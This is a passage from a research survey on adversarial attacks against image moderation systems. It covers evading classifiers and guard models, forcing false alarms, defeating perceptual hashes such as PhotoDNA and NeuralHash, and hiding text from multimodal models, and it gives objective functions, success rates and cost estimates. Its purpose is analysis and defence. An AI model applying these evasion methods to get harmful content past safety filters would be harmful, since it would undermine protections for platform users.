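To convert flags into a number of accounts, they used the rules Meta published at the time, which blocked a user from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. An attacker who abandons each account at the seventh flag needs 25 accounts to evade the detector with the original RayS and 12 with the stealthy version. By the same calculation, the 197 queries for Bhagoji and colleagues' drug photograph would have used up about 28 accounts. Unflagged uploads were hardly limited, since Facebook allowed 1,000 photographs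 in an album and Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day.

A spammer may be willing to use twelve accounts for one picture if thousands of people will see it, but this is only a rough estimate. A patient spammer could wait out the one-day restriction and use each account for longer. But the estimate does not account for Facebook's other layers of checks, which also make it hard for a spammer to tell why a post vanished, or for defences that look for long series of nearly identical uploads.

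An attacker can also avoid the penalty for flagged queries. Many websites buy their filter from a company that sells it to anyone, and Bhagoji and colleagues point out that an attacker can pose as another customer. The seller expects customers to submit forbidden pictures and doesn't punish them for it. The attacker could then upload only the finished picture to the website. Debenedetti and colleagues' own test used a service of this kind. At the highest price that Li and colleagues listed in 2019, $1.50 per thousand queries, the average successful attack on Clarifai's nudity filter would have cost about 34 cents. The argument about flagged queries therefore applies mainly to sites that run a private filter, or that process uploads or set thresholds in ways an outside customer cannot reproduce.

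### Evasion without querying the filter

An attack prepared on a surrogate gives the filter nothing to flag until the final upload, but many of the resulting examples fail to fool it. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that examples made to fool several surrogates at once transfer more often. In attacks aimed at a chosen wrong label, Clarifai's general image classifier gave irrelevant labels to 57 percent of the examples made with one surrogate and 76 percent of those made with several. The share given a label close to the chosen one rose from 2 to 18 percent.

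A perturbation that works on several models is less likely to depend on a quirk of one of them, but adding surrogates does not always help. In one of Bhagoji and colleagues' tests on MNIST, adding a second surrogate raised the transfer rate from 89.8 to 95.0 percent, but adding a third with a very different design lowered it to 73.5 percent.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used this approach against recent commercial systems. Their surrogates were several public versions of CLIP, the image-and-caption model. CLIP turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what it shows, so that pictures of similar things get similar lists. The attack looks for a perturbation *δ* within the budget that maximises

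Σ cos(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *f*(*t*)),

where *x* is the forbidden picture, *t* is a harmless one, *f*(*x*) is the embedding of *x*, cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and the sum runs over all the surrogates. The result still looks like *x* to a person, but resembles *t* to CLIP.

They started with ten pictures showing nudity, which two commercial detectors, NSFW Check and Nyckel, had both flagged with average confidence above 98 percent. They made ten altered copies of each, one to resemble each of five pictures of dolls and five of teddy bears, changing no pixel value by more than 8 levels out of 255. Both detectors classified all 100 copies as neutral, with average confidence of about 91 percent.

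Zhang and colleagues also asked three image-generating models to redraw the pictures as cartoons. The models refused every original. They accepted 70 to 100 percent of the altered copies, depending on the model and the toy, and the cartoons still showed nudity. This test was harder than the one with the detectors, because any of the system's safety checks could have stopped the request.

These results are worrying for anyone who relies on keeping a filter's internals secret. Models that anyone can download matched well enough to serve as surrogates here, although Alecci and colleagues list the lack of a well-matched surrogate among the obstacles to attacking modern commercial filters. The perturbations were also a quarter of the size that RayS needed on the earlier commercial detector. Still, the 100 copies came from only ten originals, and Zhang and colleagues chose the source and target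 pictures by hand. They did not post the pictures on a social network, where an image may be compressed and go through several other checks.

An attacker who has the filter's weights doesn't need to rely on transfer. When Meta released Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guard model that anyone can download, it tested the model against projected gradient descent. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), a budget of 8 levels raised the share of harmful content that the guard misclassified from 21 to 70 percent. If the attack left the original mistakes in place, its success rate was 62 percent of the items the guard had classified correctly (49 of every 79).

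### Forced false alarms on guard models

The same methods can make a filter reject harmless pictures. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies services in which a guard model checks each user's picture and written request before another AI model handles them. In the paper's scenario, an attacker such as a competing company adds a computed perturbation to ordinary-looking photographs of pets or landscapes and posts them online. People download these photographs and submit them to the service, for example to have them edited, and the guard rejects their requests. After enough false alarms, users may leave or the operator may switch the guard off.

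The guard's output depends on both the picture and the user's text, which the attacker does not know in advance. The simplest approach is to compute a perturbation that makes the guard output "unsafe" for a list of sample requests. Against Llama Guard 3 Vision, this worked 96.5 percent of the time with the sample requests, but only 68.7 percent with new, realistic ones. Making the photograph resemble a single forbidden picture did worse, at 59.2 percent, apparently because the perturbation copied details of that one picture.

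Shi and colleagues instead made the photograph resemble forbidden pictures in general. They collected many of these and computed their embeddings *z*₁ to *z*ₙ with the guard's own image encoder *f*, the part of the model that turns pictures into embeddings. The attack then increases

log [ (1/*n*) Σ exp(cos(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *zⱼ*)/*τ*) ],

where *x* is now the harmless photograph and *τ* controls how strongly the closest forbidden pictures dominate. If *τ* is 0.1, a forbidden picture with a similarity of 0.6 counts about seven times as much as one with a similarity of 0.4. The perturbation can therefore head for whichever forbidden pictures are easiest to reach, while the others keep it from copying one too closely. At each step, the attack also checks the guard's actual answer to a sample request and adjusts the perturbation to make "unsafe" more likely.

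They tested the attack on four guard models: Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. They used 100 photographs of everyday scenes from each of two public collections. With full access to the guard's weights and a noise limit of 16 levels out of 255, 75.6 to 85.9 percent of the attacks succeeded with realistic requests that the attack had not used. A photograph sent without text set off Llama Guard 75 to 78 percent of the time.

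The attacker could also choose which type of violation the filter reported. Using forbidden pictures of only one type, Shi and colleagues made Llama Guard label harmless photographs as violent crimes 80.6 percent of the time and as sex-related crimes 79.8 percent of the time. Such a label could be much worse for the person who submitted the photograph than a general error message.

Many services compress or resize pictures before checking them. Processing of this kind weakened the attack on Llama Guard but did not stop it. At a budget of 8 levels, the attack succeeded 78.4 percent of the time without any processing, 71.2 percent after JPEG compression, 67.0 percent after a Gaussian blur and 61.4 percent after averaging neighbouring pixels. Shi and colleagues had not designed the perturbations to withstand any of these, and an attacker who did so might succeed more often.

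Photographs made for one guard set off the others only 0.7 to 3.7 percent of the time, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the guards' different image encoders. This seems to conflict with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who fooled commercial systems without seeing inside them. Differences in method and aim could explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues wanted their pictures to transfer and used several surrogates at once. Shi and colleagues used a single guard and tuned the perturbation to its final output. They regard low transfer as an advantage, since a company attacking a competitor would not want to disable its own guard. An attacker who tries to fool many guards could therefore exceed 3.7 percent.

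### The risk for services that use open guards

The white-box figures are the relevant ones for a service that uses a downloadable guard unchanged, because the attacker can prepare everything on a private copy without facing account penalties or query limits. One photograph could also set off the same guard at every service that uses it. Many companies will retrain the guard on their own policy before using it. Shi and colleagues did not test whether retraining weakens the attack, but much of the perturbation's effect might survive if the image encoder stays the same.

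Keeping the guard secret would help against Shi and colleagues' attack, but it might help much less against an attack like Zhang and colleagues' if the guard's image encoder resembles CLIP.

A service could run two guards with different encoders and block a request only if both flag it. Judging by the transfer rates, a photograph made for one guard would then get a request blocked at most about 4 percent of the time. But this rule makes evasion easier, because a spammer would need to fool only one guard. Blocking a request if either guard flags it makes evasion harder, but a photograph made for either guard could then get a request blocked. An attacker with both guards' weights could also try to fool both with the same picture, which Shi and colleagues did not attempt.

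Penalties create a similar conflict. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that suspending accounts after several flagged uploads makes black-box evasion harder, but the same rule would punish people who innocently submit altered photographs. A human reviewer would see nothing wrong in the photographs and could quickly clear these users, but this protects them only if the review happens before the penalty takes effect.

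An attacker who causes false alarms is also less certain to gain than a spammer who evades a filter, because the altered photographs have to spread and enough people have to submit them to the right service. Shi and colleagues simulated the users' requests but not the spread of the photographs, so their success rates measure how often the guard rejects an altered photograph that someone submits, not what share of a service's users would encounter one.

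## Experiments on filters that match known images

Comparing an upload's fingerprint with those of banned images is simpler than classifying the upload, but attackers may still want to cause missed matches or false alarms. Someone reposting a banned picture needs to move its fingerprint away from the listed one, while causing a false alarm requires a harmless picture whose fingerprint is close to a listed one.

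### How a perceptual hash works

The average hash, one of the simplest perceptual hashes, shrinks a picture to a small grey grid, then writes 1 for each cell brighter than the grid's average and 0 for every other cell. The grid usually has 8 by 8 cells, which gives 64 bits, but this example uses 4 by 4. The table shows the brightness of each cell, from 0 (black) to 255 (white), in a banned photograph and in a copy with a light caption added in the bottom right corner.

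| Banned photograph | Bits | Copy with caption | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 210, 190, 60 | 1110 | 200, 210, 190, 60 | 1110 |
| 180, 220, 120, 50 | 1110 | 180, 220, 120, 50 | 1100 |
| 90, 130, 40, 30 | 0100 | 90, 130, 40, 30 | 0100 |
| 70, 60, 20, 10 | 0000 | 70, 60, 180, 170 | 0011 |

The caption turns two dark cells light, which flips two bits. It also raises the average brightness from 105 to 125, so a cell at 120 changes from 1 to 0 even though the cell itself did not change. The fingerprints now differ in 3 of their 16 bits. A site that accepts up to 2 differing bits as a match will miss the copy, and one that accepts up to 4 will catch it. Brightening the whole photograph by 20 levels would not flip any bits, because the average would rise by 20 too.

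The looser threshold also matches more unrelated pictures. There are 65,536 possible 16-bit fingerprints. Of these, 137 are within 2 bits of a banned picture's fingerprint and 2,517 are within 4. If unrelated pictures had evenly spread fingerprints, the chance of a false match would rise from 0.2 to 3.8 percent for each banned picture on the list. Real systems use longer fingerprints, which makes accidental matches much rarer. But their lists can contain millions of images, and the fingerprints of real pictures are not evenly spread, because many pictures look alike.

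Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, measured the trade-off between false matches and missed copies in PhotoDNA, a Microsoft fingerprint that more than 150 organisations use, mainly to find images of child sexual abuse. They compared 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces with one another, without altering any. Microsoft does not publish PhotoDNA's matching threshold, so they tried two values that earlier research had recommended. At the stricter threshold, PhotoDNA falsely matched one pair of different pictures and missed 24.1 percent of the near-identical copies in the collection. At the looser one, it falsely matched 32 pairs and missed 17.8 percent.

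The European Commission has cited an estimate that PhotoDNA makes at most one false match in 50 billion. The estimate comes from Hany Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found no explanation of how he arrived at it. Their test involved about 20.5 billion pairs of photographs. If the rate is counted per pair, one false match is not far from Farid's estimate, but 32 false matches is a rate of one in about 640 million. Faces photographed from the front resemble one another more than most pictures do, and the same test on photographs without people produced no false matches.

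### Avoiding a match

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, so a messaging company that uses it cannot match pictures on its servers. Companies and governments have therefore proposed client-side scanning, in which the phone computes the fingerprint before it encrypts the picture. Putting the fingerprinting software on the phone also gives an attacker a private copy of it.

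Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested whether altered images could evade five perceptual hashes, including the average hash and PDQ, which Meta developed and released to the public. They used 100,000 random photographs from ImageNet as the banned list, tried to alter 1,000 of them so that they no longer matched their originals, and repeated the experiment ten times with new samples. The main attack used only the fingerprints that the software returned. It failed on only one image, against the average hash. The altered pictures still showed the same content, although PDQ seemed to require the most visible changes.

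An operator could respond by loosening the threshold. Jain and colleagues estimated how many harmless pictures this would flag on WhatsApp, whose users shared 4.5 billion images a day in 2017. PDQ fingerprints have 256 bits. If the system treated two fingerprints as a match when they differed by up to 70 bits, it would wrongly flag about 1 million images a day. At 85 bits the figure would be 130 million, and at 90 bits 1.6 billion, more than a third of all the images. These are rough estimates that assume people's private pictures resemble ImageNet's. Expanding the list of known images from 100,000 to 500,000 raised the rate of false matches at the strictest threshold about fivefold.

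Even with the larger list and the loosest threshold, 23.4 percent of the altered pictures evaded PDQ. The system caught the others only because their new fingerprints happened to be close to those of different banned images.

Adding altered copies to the list of known images would not help much. Jain and colleagues altered each of 100 pictures 50 times, and the fingerprints of each picture's versions differed from one another by about as much as the threshold for a match. A site that listed one version would therefore often miss another.

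### Apple's NeuralHash and forced collisions

In 2021, Apple proposed checking photographs on customers' devices before upload to iCloud. Its fingerprinting method, NeuralHash, uses a neural network to describe a picture in 128 numbers, then reduces these to 96 bits. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues extracted the network from a Mac, which gave them white-box access.

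The researchers first tried to force collisions, in which a harmless picture gets the same fingerprint as a listed one. Apple stored the real list on devices only in encrypted form, so the researchers made a substitute list from 20,580 photographs of dogs. They then altered 10,000 ImageNet photographs, aiming each at the dog photograph whose fingerprint was already closest to its own, and 90.81 percent ended up with an identical fingerprint. Many of the altered photographs had patches of false colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice.

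An attacker would need to know at least one fingerprint on the real list to incriminate someone this way. Struppek and colleagues also worried about whoever controls the list. A government could add a fingerprint of its own, circulate political pictures altered to match it, and identify the people who saved them.

Attempts to change a picture's fingerprint succeeded on all 10,000 photographs, but a single changed bit counted as success. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that Apple's documents also allow for near matches, so a picture with one changed bit may still match. The attack still worked every time when Struppek and colleagues required it to change half of the bits. Among ordinary edits, moderate compression changed about 2 percent of the bits, while some edits that anyone can make in an image editor changed more than a third.

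Apple withdrew the proposal after strong criticism, but NeuralHash is still on its devices. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested unaltered photographs of faces and found 12 collisions, in which different photographs had the same NeuralHash fingerprint. They found the first after about 70,000 photographs. With an ideal 96-bit fingerprint, they would have needed about 281 trillion photographs to find one.

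### Tests from 2025 and 2026

PhotoDNA was harder to study than NeuralHash because researchers could compute its fingerprints with leaked code but had no explanation of the steps. In March 2026, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel published *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, which mathematically describes a function that gave the same fingerprints as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. The function is piecewise linear, so the linear account of adversarial examples applies to it directly. Attacks based on this description, whether to avoid or force matches, had success rates at or near 100 percent and took seconds or minutes on a laptop. The security news site CyberInsider reports that Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the version now in use.

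In *Atkscopes* (2025), Zhang, Sun and colleagues had already fooled PhotoDNA, PDQ, NeuralHash and pHash with a single method, again for both purposes. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms* (2026), Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues used language models to improve attack programs.

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, finding PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash significantly robust. They used a black-box attack designed to need few queries, which may explain much of the difference.

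Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, also found that access makes a large difference. They attacked eight fingerprints computed by neural networks, with and without a two-part defence. In the first part, called hardening, the site adds a perturbation to a picture before publishing it, which makes later copies harder to push out of range. In the second, when someone uploads a picture, the site adds random noise to it and to the listed picture, compares the two, repeats this many times and goes with the majority result. The table shows the average attack success rate in percent.

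| Defence | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 20.6 |
| Repeated noisy comparison | 43.8 | 18.0 |
| Repeated noisy comparison and hardening | 11.8 | 1.3 |

The bottom row applies only to pictures that a site can alter before anyone else has them. This may suit a photographer who wants to trace copies of new work. But a banned picture is usually in circulation before a site lists it, so the middle row is the relevant one for most content filters. The full defence also made some fingerprints miss more ordinary edited copies. For the SSCD fingerprint, the share missed rose from 0.5 to 23.6 percent.

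The noisy comparisons also provide certified robustness, but only against perturbations much smaller than most of those tested. In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had trained fingerprints specifically for certified robustness. Sun and colleagues tested two of these, and white-box attacks with larger perturbations still succeeded against them about 94 percent of the time without the new defence. One of the two, C-PDQ, also matched every pair of unrelated pictures, so its results mean little. Excluding it would raise the lowest white-box average in the table from 11.8 to 13.5 percent.

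### How operators can respond

An operator can keep the fingerprinting software on its own servers, so that an attacker learns only whether an upload stays up. The difference between 98.6 and 20.6 percent in Sun and colleagues' test suggests that this helps a lot. Client-side scanning rules it out, however, and the leak of PhotoDNA shows that secrecy may not last. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of client-side scanning by security researchers, says that an alteration that fools one perceptual hash is likely to fool many others. Keeping one algorithm secret may therefore protect it less than its owner expects.

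Confirming each match with a second, different fingerprint makes false alarms harder to force, because a harmless picture must then resemble the same banned image under both fingerprints, but it does not help against evasion. Choosing whether to require both matches or accept either involves the same trade-off as with two guard models.

People can also check matches before anyone is reported. Apple's engineers said an account would need about 30 matches before Apple could look at the pictures, and that Apple might make further checks before reporting the user. An attacker would have to get about 30 altered pictures into a victim's account, and a reviewer would then see that they were harmless.

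Requiring a minimum number of matches before flagging a user protects innocent users but does not stop people who alter banned pictures. Jain and colleagues modelled two people who each share 1,000 pictures. One shares only harmless pictures, and the other includes 100 banned ones, all altered. The two were about equally likely to reach any given number of matches, because an altered picture matched the list about as rarely as a harmless one.

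Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite Meta's false positive rate for 2024, which was 0.12 percent after appeals, and point out that users may lose access to their accounts while they wait for a review.

A picture that avoids a match still goes to the site's classifiers, which can detect nudity but cannot determine from the pixels whether the person shown agreed to publication. For intimate images shared without consent, a match with a reported picture may therefore be the only automatic sign that an upload is forbidden. Recent laws on matching concentrate on these images.

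### What the law requires

The UK regulator Ofcom writes codes of practice under the Online Safety Act. Its *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) announced that the codes would recommend matching for certain services. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 1st June 2026* describes "a clear legal expectation" that these services will use perceptual hashes or tools shown to be equally effective. According to Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal Content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services*, the measure covers pornography sites, file-sharing services and sites with more than 700,000 monthly UK users if the risk of intimate image abuse is high, and large services even if the risk is medium. Global Dating Insights' *Ofcom Strengthens Rules on Non-Consensual Intimate Images* reports that Ofcom has since issued the amended codes and begun to examine how services are adopting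 the technology. Because the codes concern a service's systems, one altered copy that avoids a match would probably not put the service in breach.

The US Take It Down Act is narrower. Since 19 May 2026, platforms must remove an intimate image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), the consumer protection agency that enforces the law. Platforms must make "reasonable efforts" to find the copies, though Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that some points of the law are uncertain. An altered copy is not identical, so a platform that misses one may not have broken the law until the victim reports that copy too. Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act* explains that the FTC encourages platforms to use hashes and share them. Penalties can exceed $53,000 per violation, according to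 Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down*, which gives platforms a reason to remove doubtful matches too.

EU law allows providers to match images in private messages but does not require it. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) explains that a temporary regulation lets providers scan unencrypted messages for child sexual abuse material until 3 April 2028. Negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages from the proposed permanent rules, but the talks ended without agreement in December 2026, as Lekander (2026) reports in *EU's Chat Control 2.0 talks over mass message scanning collapse*. A provider therefore breaks no EU duty to scan if it misses an altered picture, but a false match may lead a stranger to examine someone's private photographs.

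## Audits of moderation services with simple edits and hidden text

An upload that matches nothing on a site's list still has to pass a classifier, often a commercial service. Researchers can audit such a service from outside by submitting pictures before and after edits that require no knowledge of the model, then counting how many answers change. These audits test products that sites use today, but without the sites' other checks.

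### Seven ordinary edits

In July 2026, Alecci and colleagues reported an audit of OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's SafeSearch that used about 600,000 queries. They tested whether filters built on large general-purpose models, as OpenAI's is, withstand altered pictures better than older designs. They used seven edits that common image software can make: two kinds of blur, two kinds of random noise, conversion to grey, colour inversion as in a photographic negative, and a swap of the red, green and blue channels. None was tailored to a particular service.

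The comparison of the three services used 1,000 images from LSPD, a public collection for testing pornography filters. Before any edit, OpenAI's filter flagged 912 of them, Amazon's 962 and Google's 985. The table shows how many of its flagged images each filter passed as safe after an edit, calculated from the published percentages.

| Edit | Amazon, of 962 | OpenAI, of 912 | Google, of 985 |
|---|---|---|---|
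| Colours inverted | 423 (43.97%) | 74 (8.11%) | 62 (6.29%) |
| Converted to grey | 17 (1.77%) | 38 (4.17%) | 11 (1.12%) |
| Colour channels swapped | 30 (3.12%) | 12 (1.32%) | 8 (0.81%) |
| Speckle noise, similarity of at least 0.6 | 438 (45.53%) | 277 (30.37%) | 312 (31.68%) |

Amazon's filter caught more of the unaltered pictures than OpenAI's, but inverting the colours got almost half of them past it. Good results on ordinary pictures therefore don't reliably predict good results on altered ones. Colour alone can't explain the failure, because removing or swapping the colours had little effect. Inversion also turns light areas dark, and Amazon's training data may have contained few colour-inverted pictures, but the company does not publish enough about the model to check.

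OpenAI's filter had no clear advantage over Google's. With speckle noise, the two differed by 1.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance with samples of this size.

### How much the noise changes a picture

Speckle noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. With enough of it, any picture disappears, and a filter that then answers "safe" has made no mistake. Alecci and colleagues therefore limited the noise and blur with MS-SSIM, a measure of similarity that compares two versions of a picture patch by patch and at several sizes. Identical pictures score 1. The main part of the score for one patch is

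*s* = (2*σ*ₓᵧ + *C*) / (*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ² + *C*).

Here *σ*ₓ² and *σ*ᵧ² are the variances of brightness within the patch in the original and edited versions, *σ*ₓᵧ measures how closely brightness in the two versions rises and falls together, and *C* is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose someone adds random noise with the same variance as the detail in the patch. Then *σ*ᵧ² is twice *σ*ₓ², while *σ*ₓᵧ still equals *σ*ₓ², so *s* is about 2/3. In a single patch, a score of 0.6 therefore allows noise somewhat stronger than the detail. Noise this strong is plainly visible, even if the subject of the picture remains clear.

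The measure does not suit inverted colours. In a negative, bright areas become dark and dark areas become bright, so *σ*ₓᵧ equals −*σ*ₓ² and *s* falls to about −1, although a viewer may recognise the picture at once. Alecci and colleagues applied the limit only to edits with adjustable strength. They used the measure to judge whether the content survived and did not ask viewers.

For each picture, Alecci and colleagues used the strongest noise tested that still gave a similarity score of at least 0.6. An evader could try several strengths and would succeed more often. When the researchers removed the similarity limit, all 912 pictures passed OpenAI's filter at some level of Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount, and 908 passed with speckles. Blur worked on 784 or 813, depending on the type. Some of these pictures may have been ruined, but for both types of noise, half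 of the pictures that passed did so at no more than about 40 percent of the maximum strength.

These success rates are lower than those of computed noise, but each attempt takes only one upload. The stealthy attack of Debenedetti and colleagues would have used up about 12 accounts for one picture, at seven flags per account. If a site's filter behaved like OpenAI's and each speckled picture had a 30 percent chance of passing, a spammer would get about three different pictures through per account. A harasser who needs one particular picture gains less, since that picture may be among the 70 percent that fail.

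### Differences between kinds of content

Alecci and colleagues tested OpenAI's filter on two more collections. They took 3,010 images of sex, violence and self-harm from *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) and 11,605 captioned pictures from Meta's Hateful Memes set. Inverting the colours removed the flag from 244 of 704 flagged UnsafeBench images (34.66 percent) and 287 of 1,337 flagged memes (21.47 percent), compared with 8.11 percent of the pornography. Converting the images to greyscale removed 16.34 percent of the flags on UnsafeBench images and 13.61 percent of those on memes.

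In UnsafeBench, self-harm was the easiest content to get past the filter, followed by sexual content, when results were averaged over all the edits. Violence was the hardest at most levels of similarity.

Part of this difference may come from how the audit counted successful attacks. It treated the filter's answer on the unedited image as correct, which separates robustness from accuracy but also includes false alarms. If a filter wrongly flags a harmless picture and passes it after an edit, the audit records a successful attack. This hardly matters for a collection of pornography, but UnsafeBench contains more safe images than unsafe ones. OpenAI's filter does not check images for hate, so its 1,337 flags on the memes must concern sex, violence or self-harm, and an operator can learn little about hateful memes from the result.

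The comparison between companies also depends on the thresholds that Alecci and colleagues chose for Amazon and Google. A site that also blocked pictures Google rated "possible" would probably miss fewer of the edited pictures but raise more false alarms. The only test set used on all three services contained only pornography, so their ranking could differ for violence.

The audit did not upload any images through a social network. There, compression could remove some of the speckles, and other checks might detect an account that repeatedly posts negatives.

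### Text that people can read and models miss

Some banned pictures are harmful only because of the words in them, such as a threat or the address of a scam site. An evader can write these words so that people still read them but a model doesn't. *Making MLLMs Blind* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces SmuggleBench, a test set of 1,700 such images. About two thirds came from the web, and the researchers generated the rest. Three people checked each image, and it stayed in the set only if at least two could read the message clearly.

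The researchers gave each model an image and asked it to write down any text, then to classify the image as safe or unsafe. This let them measure reading and judgement separately. The table gives the results for two commercial models in percent.

| How the image hides the message | Images | GPT-5: called safe | GPT-5: text read | Gemini 2.5 Pro: called safe | Gemini 2.5 Pro: text read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
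| Tiny letters | 200 | 98.0 | 18.2 | 80.0 | 40.2 |
| Partly covered letters | 200 | 98.9 | 9.7 | 82.9 | 22.7 |
| Colour close to the background | 200 | 99.5 | 4.0 | 96.0 | 5.5 |
| Messy handwriting | 200 | 95.4 | 15.8 | 60.8 | 44.4 |
| Distorted or decorative letters | 200 | 100.0 | 11.1 | 91.0 | 21.1 |
| Letters formed by an AI-generated scene | 400 | 99.5 | 0.3 | 98.8 | 1.8 |
| Buried in a long text | 100 | 98.0 | 42.3 | 84.0 | 62.6 |
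| Disguised as a stamp, receipt or similar | 100 | 99.0 | 58.0 | 87.0 | 72.0 |
| Split into a visual puzzle | 100 | 99.0 | 35.0 | 80.0 | 58.0 |
| Average of the nine methods | | 98.6 | 21.6 | 84.5 | 36.5 |

Four models from the open Qwen3-VL family fell between these two, at 87.7 to 91.9 percent. The largest, with 235 billion parameters, did barely better than the one with 8 billion.

Scenes made by an image generator were the most reliable disguise overall. The generator arranges trees or the foam on a coffee so that their light and dark areas form letters that a person can see by stepping back. Gemini read 1.8 percent of these messages, so nearly all of its errors on them came from failing to read the text. Handwriting was the weakest disguise against Gemini, which read almost half of it.

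In most of the images with disguised objects, Gemini and GPT-5 each read the text but still classified the image as safe, so reading was not the main obstacle. Of these images, Gemini read the text in 72 percent and classified 87 percent as safe, so it must have done both in at least 59 percent (72 + 87 − 100). The same calculation gives at least 57 percent for GPT-5.

These minimums depend on a generous definition of reading. Li, Ma and colleagues counted a message as read if the model's answer contained all of its characters, in any order, so a model that wrote "milk" would get credit for reading "kill". This matters more for English, where a long answer contains most of the alphabet, than for Chinese, where a message uses only a few of thousands of characters. The true reading rates may be lower, especially for messages buried in long texts, and more of the errors may be failures to read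 than the table suggests.

SmuggleBench also lacks a comparison with the same messages in plain type. For every method, GPT-5 labeled at least 95 percent of the images safe, including most of those whose text it had read. It may have had a high threshold for labeling a short phrase a violation, in which case some of the messages would have passed without a disguise.

### Step-by-step reasoning and extra training

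Li, Ma and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they told the largest Qwen3-VL model to look for strange textures, copy out all text however small, consider hidden meanings and only then decide. The share of harmful images it labeled safe fell from 90.4 to 83.2 percent, while the share of messages it read rose only from 31.1 to 32.8 percent. False alarms on 1,700 ordinary images rose from 1.5 to 4.2 percent. The instructions did not help with letters formed by a scene, because the model must detect text before it can reason about it.

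Extra training had a much larger effect on the verdicts. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on half of the harmful images and half of the ordinary ones, then tested it on the rest. The share of harmful images it called safe dropped from 95.0 to 13.5 percent, but its reading accuracy rose by only about ten percentage points, to 34.9 percent.

For tiny letters, the trained model flagged 97.6 percent of the images and read the text in 44.6 percent, so it flagged at least 53 percent without reading the text. Li, Ma and colleagues infer that it mostly learned to recognize how such images look. A model like this might also flag a harmless greeting in tiny or decorative letters, and the ordinary images in the test may have included few such examples.

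False alarms rose from 1.6 to 8.2 percent even on the ordinary images. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 uploads carry a hidden harmful message. The trained model would catch 865 of them instead of 50, but it would also flag about 8,100 harmless uploads, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. The model could still be useful for choosing which uploads people review, but not for deleting posts automatically.

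### Whether later models do better

Li, Ma and colleagues also tested newer models on a tenth of SmuggleBench. Gemini 3 Pro labeled 83.2 percent of the images safe and Claude Opus 4.5 labeled 82.4 percent safe, rates similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini 3 Pro seemed better at handwriting, where it labeled 38.5 percent of images safe, but this figure appears to rest on only 13 images.

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, tested still later models in October 2026. Their 1,076 images came from a working moderation system and were mostly profile photos, with web addresses, contact details or slogans worked into the broad shapes of the picture. They scored transcriptions out of 100, with partial credit for nearly correct answers. Six people scored 98.6, Claude Opus 5 scored 22.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2 and GPT-6 Astra 8.3. Every image used this trick, so the scores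 do not show how common it is among uploads. The scores also measure reading, and a model that misses the text might still flag the picture for another reason.

A simple remedy is to shrink the picture before giving it to the model, which makes hidden words easier to read, as stepping back does for a person. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, tested this on 300 images in which sharply outlined words lie over different words made of soft shading. At 512 by 512 pixels, people read the shaded words in 96.3 percent of the images. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, read them in at most 1 percent, even when the instructions described both layers. At 64 by 64 pixels, the models read them in 93.7 to 100 percent. *SemVink* (2025) had found a similar jump in earlier models, from at most 5.36 percent to at least 91 percent.

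Shrinking helped much less on the images from the moderation system. When Peng and colleagues reduced them to 40 by 40 pixels, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 44.9, but Claude Opus 5's fell to 11.1 and GPT-6 Astra's to 6.3. Almost all of these images mixed Chinese characters with Latin letters, and detailed characters are harder to read after shrinking than large English capitals. A filter would also have to check the full-size picture, because neither people nor models could read the sharp outlines at the small size in the test by İncidelen and colleagues.

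To find out why models miss this text, Peng and colleagues examined a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. They trained a simple classifier on the output of its image encoder to tell pictures with hidden text from matching pictures without it. Given one of each, the classifier would rank them correctly about 96 to 98 times out of 100, so the encoder's output did contain information about whether hidden text was present. A similar test for identifying the character gave much worse results, with a score of 0.72 for Chinese, where guessing gives 0.5.

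Fine texture was a large part of the problem. When the researchers reduced each picture to 64 tokens, the pieces in which the model processes an image, the model scored 29.2. Heavily blurring the pictures as well raised the score to 67.0. Changing the contrast helped far less.

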